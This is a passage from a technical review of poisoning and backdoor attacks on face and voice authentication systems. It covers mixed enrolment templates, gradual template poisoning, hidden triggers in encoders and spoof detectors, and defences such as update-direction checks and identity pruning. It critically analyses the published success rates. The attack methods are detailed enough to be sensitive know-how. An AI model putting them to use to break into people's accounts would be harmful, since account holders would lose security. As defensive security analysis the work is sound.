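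A second version of the experiment should clone people who have no genuine samples in the training data, because most bank customers have none there. It would show whether an attacker can harm a user through the encoder without changing her enrolment.

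## How mixed enrolment samples let an attacker in alongside the real user

An attacker who gets his own photos or recordings into a customer's enrolment data may produce a template that matches them both. He can then enter her account with his own face or voice for as long as the template stays in use. She can still log in, so she has little reason to complain, whereas a customer locked out by altered enrolment photos will notice and enrol again.

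### Averaging two people into one template

Suppose a system averages ten enrolment embeddings, five from the user and five from an attacker. The user's embeddings lie around a centre u and the attacker's around a centre a. Both centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a common simplification for unrelated people. The template, scaled to length 1, is

t = (u + a) / √2

so each centre has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.707, to the template.

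A fresh sample never falls exactly on its owner's centre. If it usually scores 0.70 against that centre, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to the other person, it scores 0.70 × 0.707, or about 0.495, against the mixed template. The same tampering can therefore let both the attacker and the customer into a system with a threshold of 0.4, but lock them both out of one with a threshold of 0.5.

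| Attacker's samples out of ten | User's usual score | Attacker's usual score | Accepted at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | User |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.17 | User |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.39 | User |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.495 | Both |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | Attacker |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.68 | Attacker |

The squares of the two scores always add up to 0.49, so one person's score can rise only if the other's falls. With these numbers, no mixture gets typical samples from both people past a threshold above 0.495. The limit is higher if the attacker resembles the user. If the two centres had a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0, an even mixture would give both people a score of about 0.54.

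Real templates are noisier than this, because the average of five samples doesn't fall exactly on a person's centre. If each enrolment sample also scores 0.70 against its owner's centre, and the samples vary independently, a fresh sample scores about 0.67 against a clean ten-sample template and about 0.45 against one made of five samples from each person.

A system that stores the enrolment samples separately and accepts the closest match is easier to fool than one that averages them. It compares the attacker's new photo with his enrolled one, so the user's photos don't lower his score. One bad sample may be enough to let him in, and raising the match threshold affects him no more than it affects the user.

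### Replacing half of a user's voice recordings

Li and colleagues tested mixed enrolment on two speaker encoders. Deep Speaker learns with the triplet loss, while the VGG model, from the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, learns by classifying the speakers in its training set. They trained each encoder on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and separately on VoxCeleb2. They trained the LibriSpeech versions on 1,172 speakers and tested them on 1,166 others, and they tested the VoxCeleb2 versions on VoxCeleb1. Except when training the VGG model on VoxCeleb2, they kept only ten recordings per person, to be closer to the three or four that a commercial product collects.

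Li and colleagues then registered new users and replaced half of each victim's recordings with unaltered recordings of an attacker. The system stored the average embedding of this mixed set, and the attacker tried to log in with his own voice. They repeated this with encoders they had already poisoned by adding the attacker's recordings to the training data under the names of 5% or 10% of the speakers. The victims were not among those speakers.

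| Encoder and training data | Clean encoder | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb2 | 93.7% | 95.3% | not given |
| VGG model, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG model, VoxCeleb2 | 99.7% | 99.5% | not given |

The table gives the share of attacks in which the attacker logged in. That share was already between 88.0% and 99.7% with a clean encoder, so most of the success came from the mixed template. Poisoning the encoder as well raised the share from 88.0% to 93.2% in one setting and lowered it from 88.5% to 79.5% in another. One possible reason for the drop is that the attacker's voice appeared under many names, and training the encoder to tell those names apart may have scattered his embeddings.

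Chance may also explain some of these changes, since each result is a single figure without a margin of error. With 100 victims in a setting, for example, and a true success rate of 88%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 82% and 94%. On this evidence, an attacker who can already tamper with registrations would gain little from also tampering with the training data, which is much harder to reach.

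Overall recognition accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points in any setting. For Deep Speaker on LibriSpeech, it was 98.5% with clean training data, 98.2% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 98.3% at 10%.

The success rates measure only how often the system falsely accepts the attacker. Li and colleagues say the attack should leave both people able to log in, but they did not report how often the system rejected the victims afterwards. In an even mixture, the two people's scores should be about equally low. If so, when an attack succeeds 88% of the time, the system might also reject roughly 12% of the victim's own attempts, which she could well notice.

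The results also depend on the threshold. Li and colleagues report accuracy rather than a false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold. A system set to accept only one stranger in 10,000 might reject many of the matches against these mixed samples.

To replace the recordings, the attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the service while she registers, for instance by taking over her home router. Encryption should normally stop this, but the researchers point out that a victim can be tricked into accepting the attacker's security certificate. They also built Guardian, a detector for mixed accounts.

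### Mixed photos in a face classifier

Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, had tried the same kind of attack on faces. They used a ready-made version of FaceNet with a classifier that assigns each embedding to an enrolled person. Each user supplied ten photos, and the attacker replaced one to five of a victim's with ordinary photos of himself.

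The researchers ran this on FEI, a collection of 200 people photographed mostly against a white background, and on a subset of LFW with 158 celebrities in varied surroundings. In each collection, they assigned a third of the people to be victims, a third attackers and a third unaffected users.

The attack worked better as the number of replaced photos rose. With five of the ten replaced, the classifier identified more than 90% of the victim's photos and more than 90% of the attacker's as the victim. Some attackers were easier to recognise than their victims. Choosing an attacker who looked like the victim, such as a brother, gave no significant advantage over choosing one at random.

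Cole and colleagues suggest that FaceNet looks for features the attacker and victim have in common. A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to give the same name to two separate regions of the embedding space. Their plot of the embeddings supports this, because the attackers' photos tended to form groups apart from the victims'. This explanation would also account for why resemblance made so little difference.

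These percentages are recognition rates among enrolled people, so they don't translate directly into false acceptance and false rejection rates at a login threshold. The classifier had learned each attacker's face only under the victim's name, which makes a match easier than in a system that can reject a face as unknown.

Cole and colleagues also tried BioID, a commercial face login app. A woman enrolled first, then a man enrolled his face in the same account, and afterwards both could log in. They tested only one pair of people, who used the app normally and did not intercept any photos, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could get his photos in.

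### One crafted image against a trained classifier

One bad photo in ten has little effect on an average. In the example above, it would lower the user's usual score only from 0.70 to 0.696. A classifier trained on each user's samples lacks this protection, because a single carefully chosen sample can shift the boundary it learns.

*Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between groups of embeddings, in this case from FaceNet. Each attack added one synthetic image to the training data, and the most successful caused an authentication error of more than 50%.

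A related master's thesis, Garofalo's *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, explains the principle using OpenFace, another face encoder. The attack first searches for the embedding that would most increase the classifier's errors if added to the training data. It then searches for changes to a face image that bring the image's embedding close to that one. In the thesis, one such sample reduced accuracy by about 45%.

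Both headline figures in *Fishy Faces* measure overall error, so they don't show how many users the classifier rejected and how many strangers it accepted. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) groups the paper with attacks that change a template until it no longer matches the real user. *Fishy Faces* is therefore poor evidence that one crafted image can let an attacker share an account with the user.

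In 2023, other researchers proposed making the poisoned images by elastic deformation, which slightly stretches parts of a face. The method requires no knowledge of the encoder's internals, and the changes are meant to be unnoticeable to a human viewer. They tested it on several encoders with VGGFace2 photos and claimed better results than earlier attacks with fewer added images. The danger they describe is false acceptance, such as an attacker impersonating an administrator. Their claim to outperform other attacks does not show how often the poisoned system would reject the real user.

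### Cloned and blended samples at enrolment

The main experiments by Li and colleagues and by Cole and colleagues used the attacker's real recordings and photos, so a spoof detector would have no fake samples to detect. Li and colleagues also ran one test with synthetic samples, using public voice-cloning software to imitate victims among the 1,166 LibriSpeech test speakers. They gave 5% of the accounts, or about 58, five real recordings and five cloned recordings of the same person.

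Recognition accuracy was 95.6% for the victims' voices and 95.3% for the clones. Overall accuracy was 95.6%, against a baseline that Li and colleagues give as 96.1% in one place and 99.1% in another. The clones therefore lowered overall accuracy by either 0.5 or 3.5 percentage points, depending on which baseline is right.

The attacker would need to use a clone for every login, because this attack would not get his own voice accepted. A good clone might have passed even if the victim had enrolled only real recordings. Without a test of the same clones against clean templates, the experiment can't show how much the poisoned enrolment helped.

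A morph, which blends the attacker's face with the real user's, could be more useful to the attacker than separate photos of each person. If the morph's embedding lay exactly halfway between the two people's average embeddings, enrolling it alone would give the same template as averaging equal numbers of photos from each. All the enrolment photos could then be similar morphs, with no separate groups to reveal a second person. Real morphs won't all have embeddings at the halfway point, and none of the enrolment experiments above tested morphs.

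### Poisoning a template one login at a time

An attacker who misses the enrolment may get another chance if the system updates templates from later logins. Suppose it keeps every accepted sample and averages them all. When it adds a new embedding x to a template t made from n samples, the average becomes

t′ = t + (x − t) / (n + 1)

With ten stored samples, adding a new one moves the template one eleventh of the way towards it. The system only adds samples it accepts, so the attacker can't start with his own face. He needs intermediate samples that resemble the victim enough to pass but also move the template towards him. Each accepted sample lets him submit another that is closer to his own appearance, until the system accepts him without a disguise.

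*Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (2012) demonstrated this on a simple face recognition system that predates neural encoders, and noted that an attacker could use it to impersonate a user or deny her access. Lovisotto and colleagues later tested it on three neural encoders, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Their attacker knows the encoder and has one photo of the victim, but does not know her stored template. He wears glasses with a coloured pattern that shifts his embedding towards hers.

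The researchers added the glasses pattern to photos digitally, so the intermediate samples were synthetic. They did not print the glasses or put them in front of a camera. The final test of each attack used the attacker's ordinary photos without glasses.

They ran the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten genuine enrolment samples per victim. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photos. The table gives the success rates after one, three and ten attempts to add a sample, including rejected attempts.

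| How the system compares samples | FaceNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored samples | 1%, 9%, 77% | 4%, 19%, 85% | 2%, 20%, 97% |
| Closest stored sample | 40%, 93%, 95% | 61%, 98%, 100% | 38%, 95%, 96% |
| Support vector machine trained on the user's samples | 6%, 35%, 81% | 9%, 42%, 94% | 9%, 54%, 87% |

Averaging held out longest against the attack because the ten genuine samples kept the average close to the real user. After ten accepted additions, the attacker's samples made up half the stored set, the same proportion as in the enrolment attacks. Giving recent samples more weight, which helps a system adapt quickly to changes such as a new beard, removed much of the protection the genuine samples provided. With FaceNet and averaging, it raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from 9% to 55%.

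When the attacker designed the glasses using a different encoder from the system's, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. In most failed cases, the system accepted none of the samples made with the glasses, so the template never changed. Li and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem because there is no earlier template at enrolment to reject his recordings.

Lovisotto and colleagues used lenient thresholds, set at the equal error rate of between 0.9% and 3.0%, which accept 90 to 300 times as many strangers as NIST's limit allows. A stricter threshold would leave less room for intermediate samples, so the attack might need more of them, or fail because the first one is rejected.

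### Whether the real user gets locked out

In these tests, the victim's false rejection rate hardly changed because the system kept all of her original samples, so her genuine photos still matched the updated template. The false acceptance rate for other strangers also stayed nearly the same, apart from a small rise with the support vector machine. An operator watching either rate would see little sign of the attack.

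An earlier experiment that Lovisotto and colleagues discuss had the opposite result. Its system started with five enrolment samples instead of ten and discarded old samples as it added new ones. As the attacker's samples replaced the victim's in the template, her false rejection rate rose above 40% after five poisoned samples and above 90% after ten.

The two experiments differed in other ways, including their encoders, but Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the number of enrolment samples and the rule for discarding old ones. Keeping a permanent set of genuine enrolment samples therefore protects the user from being locked out, but it can also hide the attack from her.

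### Update rules in phones and computers

Not all device makers use the rule in the simulation. The table combines Apple's descriptions of Face ID and Siri with Lovisotto and colleagues' account of Windows Hello, which they took from 2017 Microsoft documentation.

| System | What triggers an update | What limits an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Lovisotto and colleagues | Any accepted login | Only the login threshold; samples stay permanently |
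| Face ID, after a successful unlock | An accepted capture of sufficient quality | The phone uses the new data for a limited number of unlocks |
| Face ID, after a failed match | A near match followed immediately by the passcode | He must know the passcode |
| Windows Hello | A new sample, once the user enters a PIN or password again | He must know the PIN or password |
| Siri | Speech that the phone identifies as the owner's | His speech must first pass as the owner's |

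Lovisotto and colleagues compare their rule to those of Face ID and Siri. Like Face ID's, it lets a successful unlock change the template without a passcode. But the simulation keeps each sample permanently, while Apple says Face ID keeps them only temporarily. An attacker targeting an iPhone might have to repeat his work before the earlier samples expired, so the simulation's success rates should not be read as estimates for an iPhone.

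Face ID would also give the attacker fewer chances to experiment, because it asks for the passcode after five failed attempts. Its depth and infrared images are another obstacle, because the simulated glasses altered ordinary colour photos, and a printed colour pattern may look quite different in infrared.

Windows Hello's rule protects well against a stranger but less well against a relative who knows the code. It also interrupts the user, which is why device makers find unsupervised updates attractive.

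### Spotting a template that moves towards one person

One earlier defence against poisoning restores the old template if several updates in a row move it too far, but Lovisotto and colleagues object that a beard can also move a template a long way. Another checks whether the system has begun to reject more of the user's known samples, but they report that false rejections barely rose during their attack. A login system also may not have spare genuine samples for this check.

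Their own countermeasure examines the direction of each update. For a user's current centre c and a new sample xᵢ, the direction is Δᵢ = c − xᵢ. The system compares each direction with the next by computing

cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

Poisoned samples all lie towards the attacker, so this value is high for two consecutive poisoned samples. Genuine samples usually vary in more directions. If the value exceeds a limit, the system removes the suspicious samples and returns to the earlier template.

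The researchers compared poisoned sequences with more than 1.1 million genuine updates that involved changes in age, pose, facial hair or glasses. On templates made by averaging, the check detected over 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos.

The equal error rate for individual comparisons was 7.7% with FaceNet, 7.9% with ResNet-50 and 5.4% with VGG16. At FaceNet's rate, the system would wrongly flag about 77 of every 1,000 genuine comparisons. The rate rose to 11–15% for changes that involved glasses, because sunglasses in particular move many photos in the same direction. A false alarm could stop the template from adapting to the user's new appearance, though it would not itself lock her out.

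The check also can't compare directions until there is a second poisoned sample. In systems that accept the closest match, the attack succeeded with just one sample in 38% to 61% of cases. The attacker's next login with his own face might then trigger the alarm, but he would already be inside the account.

The tests compared poisoned samples that came directly after one another. In daily use, a phone's owner would probably unlock it several times between the attacker's attempts, and each genuine update would interrupt the sequence. Comparing a new sample with several earlier ones might solve this, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm.

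## How hidden triggers and poisoned spoof detectors let attackers in

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data of the shared model and later presents a trigger at login that makes the model treat him as someone else. He does not need to reach a particular customer's samples, as he would if he were tampering with enrolment.

Suppose a few hundred training photos show different people wearing the same patterned glasses, and are all labelled as one person, Maria. The faces have little in common but the glasses look nearly the same in every photo, so the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss on these photos is to associate the glasses with Maria's name. The network still learns to recognise genuine users from the far more numerous clean photos. These users don't wear the glasses, so they notice nothing wrong.

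### Early tests on a fixed list of people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger with few poisoned photos, without knowing the model or the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 poisoned photos to some 600,000 clean ones, or 0.008%, made a patterned trigger work more than 90% of the time. Five poisoned samples were enough when the trigger was one particular image instead of a pattern anyone could use. The attack also worked with physical objects in front of a camera.

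Chen and colleagues considered an insider who poisons a company's door system so that it identifies him as an employee with access to most rooms. They counted an attack as successful when the model labeled a face bearing the trigger with the name the attacker had chosen. That name must be on the model's list, as it would be if the company trained a classifier on its own staff. New customers are not on such a list, so to impersonate one in a system that uses an encoder, the attacker needs a trigger that moves his embedding close to a template that did not exist during training.

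A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let c be the point in the embedding space to which the trigger pulls a sample. If the attacker's sample has a similarity of q to c, the template has a similarity of r to c, and the rest of their variation is unrelated, the login score is about

q × r

With invented values and a trigger that works well (q = 0.9), the results at a threshold of 0.60 would be:

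| Whose account the attacker tries | Template's similarity to c | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person named on the poisoned samples | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |
| A new customer who resembles that person | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| An unrelated new customer | 0 | 0 | No |
| An accomplice who enrolled with the trigger | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |

A success rate measured on a fixed list corresponds roughly to the first row. Most bank customers belong in the third.

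### An accomplice who enrols with the trigger

Le Roux and colleagues tested the situation in the last row, where an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger and anyone who later wears the same trigger can log in as the accomplice. An earlier attack of this kind on open-set face encoders required altering the training loss as well as the data, but Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone is enough.

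Researchers poisoned five types of face encoder, all trained with ArcFace or a similar margin-based loss. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger and were labeled with the same false name, the attack succeeded in close to 100% of comparisons on seven sets of test faces. When the labels were correct and only one person's own photos carried the trigger, the researchers used a poisoning rate of 30% and the results were less reliable.

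In one complete system tested without a trigger, the clean encoder rejected 3.7% of genuine comparisons, and the encoders poisoned for this attack rejected 2.4% to 4.0%.

Lower poisoning rates also worked, up to a point. At 0.05%, the trigger still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, but at 0.01% it succeeded only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to how rarely the trigger appears during training. They used batches of 1,024 images, so a poisoning rate of 0.05% puts a poisoned image in about every second batch, and 0.01% in about every tenth. The encoder seems to forget the trigger between poisoned batches. The limit probably depends on the training method, since the classifier in Chen and colleagues' study learned a trigger from an even smaller share of poisoned images.

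This attack doesn't open a stranger's account. For many online services, the accomplice could share a password instead, so the attack is more useful where the system is supposed to check who is physically present, such as at the door of a secure building.

### The limits of a master face

An attacker without an accomplice would prefer a trigger that matches everybody, which researchers call a master face. Le Roux and colleagues tried to create one by giving the poisoned images random names. In another version, the attacker trained the encoder and changed the loss to pull faces with the trigger towards ordinary ones. Neither version succeeded in more than 15.2% of comparisons, and the highest success rates came from encoders that had learned ordinary faces badly.

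That fits the geometric limit on how many unrelated people one embedding can match. When tested alone, the encoders poisoned with random names still matched an attacker to an accomplice 95.5% to 100% of the time if both wore the trigger. In one complete system, though, the match rate for a small patch fell from 100% to 2.4%.

### From one poisoned model to the whole system

A trigger that fools an encoder still has to get past the other parts of the system. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 systems from two face detectors, two spoof detectors and five encoders, and tried 15 attack scenarios with at most one poisoned model in each. They calculated the success rate for the whole system as

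(share of faces detected) × (share passed as live) × (share of different people matched)

The table gives results for one of the 20 systems. In every row, both people wear the same trigger.

| Poisoned model and trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Encoder, wave pattern across the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
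| Spoof detector, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Spoof detector, wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Face detector, misplaced eyes and mouth | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| None, printed-style mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The clean spoof detector blocked about four in five live faces that carried the small patch, apparently because it classified them as fake. The most successful attack in the table poisoned the face detector so that it marked the eyes and mouth in the wrong places whenever the trigger was present. The alignment step then produced distorted faces, which the clean spoof detector passed and the clean encoder could not tell apart.

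The whole-system figures include only one pass through the face detector and spoof detector, but the accomplice must also pass both at enrolment. This omission may not matter much if he can keep trying.

Poisoning the encoder may explain only part of the wave pattern's success. When only the spoof detector was poisoned, the clean encoder still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with this pattern, perhaps because it obscures so much of the face. The comparison is rough because those pairs were photos of fakes, while the poisoned encoder's 95.3% comes from live faces. The small patch gives much clearer evidence of a backdoor. A clean encoder matched only 2.9% of pairs with a similar patch, compared with 97.8% for the poisoned one.

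In a preliminary test with an added face quality check, the patch had a whole-system rate of 51.3%, compared with 19.8% without the check. A filter that only removes images could not raise the rate this much, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

Attacks also succeeded less often with physical triggers. Le Roux and colleagues trained an encoder to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding it, nine times over two days. The digital version worked every time. With real photos, the whole system matched about 70% of pairs from the same day but only about 20% of pairs from different days, when the lighting and other conditions had changed. The lower figure better reflects normal use because people usually enrol and log in on different days.

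### Removing identities that the model learns too quickly

Early Identity Pruning, a defence by Le Roux and colleagues, relies on the poisoned photos being easy to learn. It tracks how accurately the encoder recognises each person in the training data. Starting at the 500th batch, it removes the person the encoder recognises best every 500 batches, until it has removed ten people.

Across the five types of encoder, the method removed the poisoned identity early, and the encoder then unlearned the trigger. By batch 3,000, the attack no longer worked at all. When one identity was poisoned, the method also removed nine harmless identities, but the finished encoders performed about as well as normally trained ones.

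The test may not detect the researchers' main attacks, which fine-tuned encoders that already recognised faces, because they observed the fast learning when they trained encoders from scratch. The test also needs the poisoned images to share one label, and an attacker who knows about the test could look for a trigger that takes longer to learn.

They also recommend large collections with many people and a limit on the number of images per person. In a collection of 5.2 million images, the size of MS1MV3, a poisoning rate of 0.05% means 2,600 images under one name, while the average person has 55. A limit of a few hundred would force the attacker below the rate that worked in the experiment.

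### Trying several voice triggers in turn

In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020), Zhai, Li and colleagues looked for a way to attack new speakers without an accomplice. They first added one trigger to recordings of every training speaker. The loss trains the encoder to separate different speakers, but the shared trigger makes their recordings more alike, so the encoder either ignores the trigger or loses much of its ability to distinguish people. In three of four settings, the trigger opened at most 2.5% of accounts. In the fourth it opened 99.5%, but the equal error rate for ordinary speech rose from 12.0% to 21.1%.

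Their solution was to sort the training speakers into 20 groups of people with similar voices and give each group its own trigger. At login, the attacker plays all 20 in turn, hoping the victim's voice is close to one of the groups. The table shows the results with 15% of the training data poisoned.

| Encoder and collection | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned | Accounts opened |
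|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

The error rate rose by more than a third in the last row of the table, though Zhai and colleagues describe the poisoned encoders as on par with clean ones. The attacker also needs up to 20 attempts. If each victim's account responds to only one trigger and the system locks after five failures, the best success rate in the table would fall to about 16%. The thresholds were also lenient, chosen to minimize the sum of false acceptances and false rejections.

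The two collections were small, with 630 speakers in TIMIT and 500 taken from VoxCeleb. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* that the clustering approach did not succeed on VoxCeleb2, which has nearly 6,000 training speakers. They instead looked for the training speaker whose voice was closest to the victim's and linked a clicking sound to that speaker's name.

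This worked up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar. The most favourable test used the 20 closest pairs found by comparing 1,211 enrolled speakers with everyone in the training set. An attacker who doesn't mind whose account he gets into could do the same, but one who wants a particular person's account may find no close match. The threshold was again lenient, set at the equal error rate.

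*MASTERKEY* (2023) makes the bolder claim that one trigger can open any legitimate user's account. It tested 53 poisoned models, each on 310 people absent from training, and included tests over the air and over telephone networks. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) also claims to let an attacker impersonate any enrolled user. The poor results for master faces are a reason to check such claims at a strict threshold, because one embedding can match many people more easily if the system accepts low scores.

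### Synthetic voices and altered speech as triggers

A trigger can be a change to the voice itself rather than an added sound. *Fake the Real* (2023) uses voice conversion to make synthetic poisoned recordings. The trigger sounds different in each recording, but software has changed the voice in the same way in all of them. Cloned voices can carry accidental traces of the software that generated them, and this attack uses such traces deliberately. *EmoAttack* (2024) similarly converts the emotion of the speech, and intense emotions worked better. Both attacks target speech classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers.

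*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a change in speaking speed as its trigger, with or without a change in pitch. People naturally speak at different speeds, so a listener has little reason to suspect the poisoned recordings. The researchers played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker in a conference room, and the trigger worked 90% of the time on both models they tested.

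In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a trigger by delaying some frequencies slightly more than others. This barely changes how the speech sounds or how many mistakes a transcription program makes. Without the trigger, one poisoned model mistook 0.2% of other people's recordings for the target speaker. Moving the delay to neighbouring frequencies cut the trigger's success rate to about 1%, but small changes in its strength mattered much less. With loud background music, the model's accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 98.9% to 28.7%, but the trigger still worked 97.0% of the time. In the room test, the trigger's success rate was 96.5% and 99.0% for two models and 78.0% for the third.

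| Study | Speakers tested | Poisoning rate | Trigger success | Effect on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | New | 15% | 45.0–63.5%, up to 20 tries | Equal error rate up by 0.9–4.4 points |
| Fortier and colleagues, one target | Fixed list | 0.85% | 97.5% | Accuracy down by 0.03 points |
| Fortier and colleagues, 50 targets | Fixed list | 16.6% | 66.0% on average | Accuracy down by 1.1 points |
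| Ye and colleagues | Fixed list | 0.6% or 2% | 98.7–99.6% | Accuracy down by at most 0.7 points |
| Xiong and colleagues | Fixed list | 5% | 94.7–99.7% | Accuracy down by at most 0.9 points |

The newest attacks have the highest success rates, but only the first row of the table measures success on new speakers, so the table doesn't show whether attacks on voice logins have improved since 2020. Xiong and colleagues used 251 speakers from each of two collections, and their clean models were right only 75% to 80% of the time on VoxCeleb1. Their results and those of Ye and colleagues apply most directly to a company that trains a classifier on its own staff or customers.

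The usual ways of repairing a poisoned model did little in these tests. Xiong and colleagues retrained one on a small set of clean recordings for 50 rounds, and the trigger still worked almost as well as before. Both teams also tried removing parts of the network, but this weakened the trigger substantially only when it also damaged ordinary recognition.

### Spoof detectors that pass chosen fakes

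A poisoned spoof detector can threaten ordinary users even when the attacker has no accomplice. If the attacker holds up a photo of the victim, the encoder should match it to the victim, so only the spoof detector can block the attack.

Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for two spoof detectors by adding a trigger to fakes and labelling them "live". Tested alone, the detectors passed at least 99.9% of fakes with the trigger. On ordinary images, the equal error rate was 2.8% before poisoning and 2.0% to 3.4% afterwards for one detector, and 4.5% before and 3.4% to 5.5% afterwards for the other.

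In the complete system, the share of fakes that passed ranged from 97.7% for the wave pattern to 7.0% for a trigger that the alignment step probably damaged. But the match rates in the table above come from comparing two different people who both wear the trigger, so they don't measure how often a photo of the victim with a trigger over her face would match her ordinary template. Glasses that cover her eyes, for example, might fool the spoof detector but keep the photo from matching her template.

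*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes a way to poison spoof detectors without visible triggers or false labels. The attacker chooses a fake, such as a particular face shown on a screen, and hides its features in photos of live people. The photos still look normal and keep their correct label, "live". The detector learns to treat the hidden features as a sign of a live person, and later accepts the chosen fake as live.

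| Spoof detector and collection | Injection rate | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen fake passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.3% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the average error hardly changed in the first case, although it rose by half. The second case is better evidence that an attack can leave ordinary performance intact. All of these injection rates are at least five times the rate Le Roux and colleagues used with false labels. An outsider would struggle to reach them, but they would be more realistic for a supplier who controls most of a collection.

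### A flawed comparison in SyntheticPop

Some voice spoof detectors check for the small pops that a speaker's breath makes in a microphone, because a recording played through a loudspeaker reproduces them poorly. In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) rebuilt one such detector and poisoned its training data by adding artificial pops to fake recordings. They report that accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

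These two figures come from detectors trained on different data. The 69% is for a detector trained on all the available recordings, while the poisoned detector was trained on a much smaller set with equal numbers of real and fake recordings.

| Training data | Real recordings rejected | Fakes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: 2,580 real and 22,800 fake | 25.5% | 31.3% | 69.3% |
| Balanced: 2,580 of each | 79.1% | 60.6% | 37.5% |
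| Balanced, 20% of labels flipped | 78.7% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| Balanced, 20% poisoned with pops | 0% | 95.9% | 14.0% |

The matching baseline is therefore 37.5%. That detector was already so bad that reversing all its answers would have made it more accurate.

Accuracy is also misleading here because about 90% of the test recordings were fakes, so a detector that accepted everything would score about 10%. The poisoned detector accepted every real recording and 95.9% of the fakes. If real and fake recordings counted equally, its accuracy would have risen from 30% to 52%, about the same as guessing.

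The detector's acceptance rate for fakes rose by 35 percentage points in the experiment, but the reason is less clear. Jamdar and Belman describe adding pops to recordings labelled as fake and don't mention changing the labels. If the labels stayed the same, the detector should have learned to associate pops with fakes and rejected more real speech, rather than accepting more fakes.

### Spoof detectors that reject real users

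An attacker could also try to make a spoof detector reject real people. He might label genuine recordings from one phone model as fake, for example, so that the detector treats that phone's background hiss as a sign of fraud. A real user gets through only if she passes both the spoof detector and the match, so her overall false rejection rate is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)

where b is the share of her attempts that the spoof detector rejects and f is the share of the remaining attempts that fail the match. With b at 1% and f at 4%, the system rejects about 5% of her attempts. If poisoning raises b to 15% for her phone, it rejects 18.4%. Enrolling again would not help her, because her template was never the problem.

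The experiments above were designed to let fakes in, so they measure this error only indirectly. Jamdar and Belman's unpoisoned detector rejected 25.5% of real recordings when trained on all the data and 79.1% when trained on the balanced set. Jamdar and Belman also lowered the decision threshold between the two tests, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a spoof detector can evidently lock out most real users without any attack. Flipping 20% of the labels at random barely changed that rate, but an attacker would choose which labels to flip.

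Iwamatsu and colleagues reported how often their detectors rejected live faces only as part of an average with the error rate on fakes. That average rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. The rejection rate for live faces could have risen by almost 13 percentage points if the error rate on fakes stayed the same, or it could have stayed flat while the detector accepted more fakes.

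## Screening samples before training and enrolment

The attacks described so far all depend on bad samples getting into training or enrolment data. Developers and operators can try to remove these samples beforehand by checking where each file came from, whether it is of the right person, whether it is synthetic, and whether it is consistent with the person's other samples.

### Source records and file hashes

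Developers can do the easiest check without opening the file. For each sample, they record who supplied it, when it arrived and who assigned the name, and they store a hash of the file. Before training, they compute the hash again and check that it matches the stored one.

Comparing each file's hash before training with the hash stored when it was screened detects images that someone replaced after the check, as in the split-view attack by Carlini and colleagues. It also detects edits by an insider to samples that a colleague has already approved. An ordinary file hash doesn't cover the label, though, so the insider could leave a photo alone and change the name on it. Hashing the file together with its label and source detects that change too, as long as the insider can't also rewrite the stored hashes.

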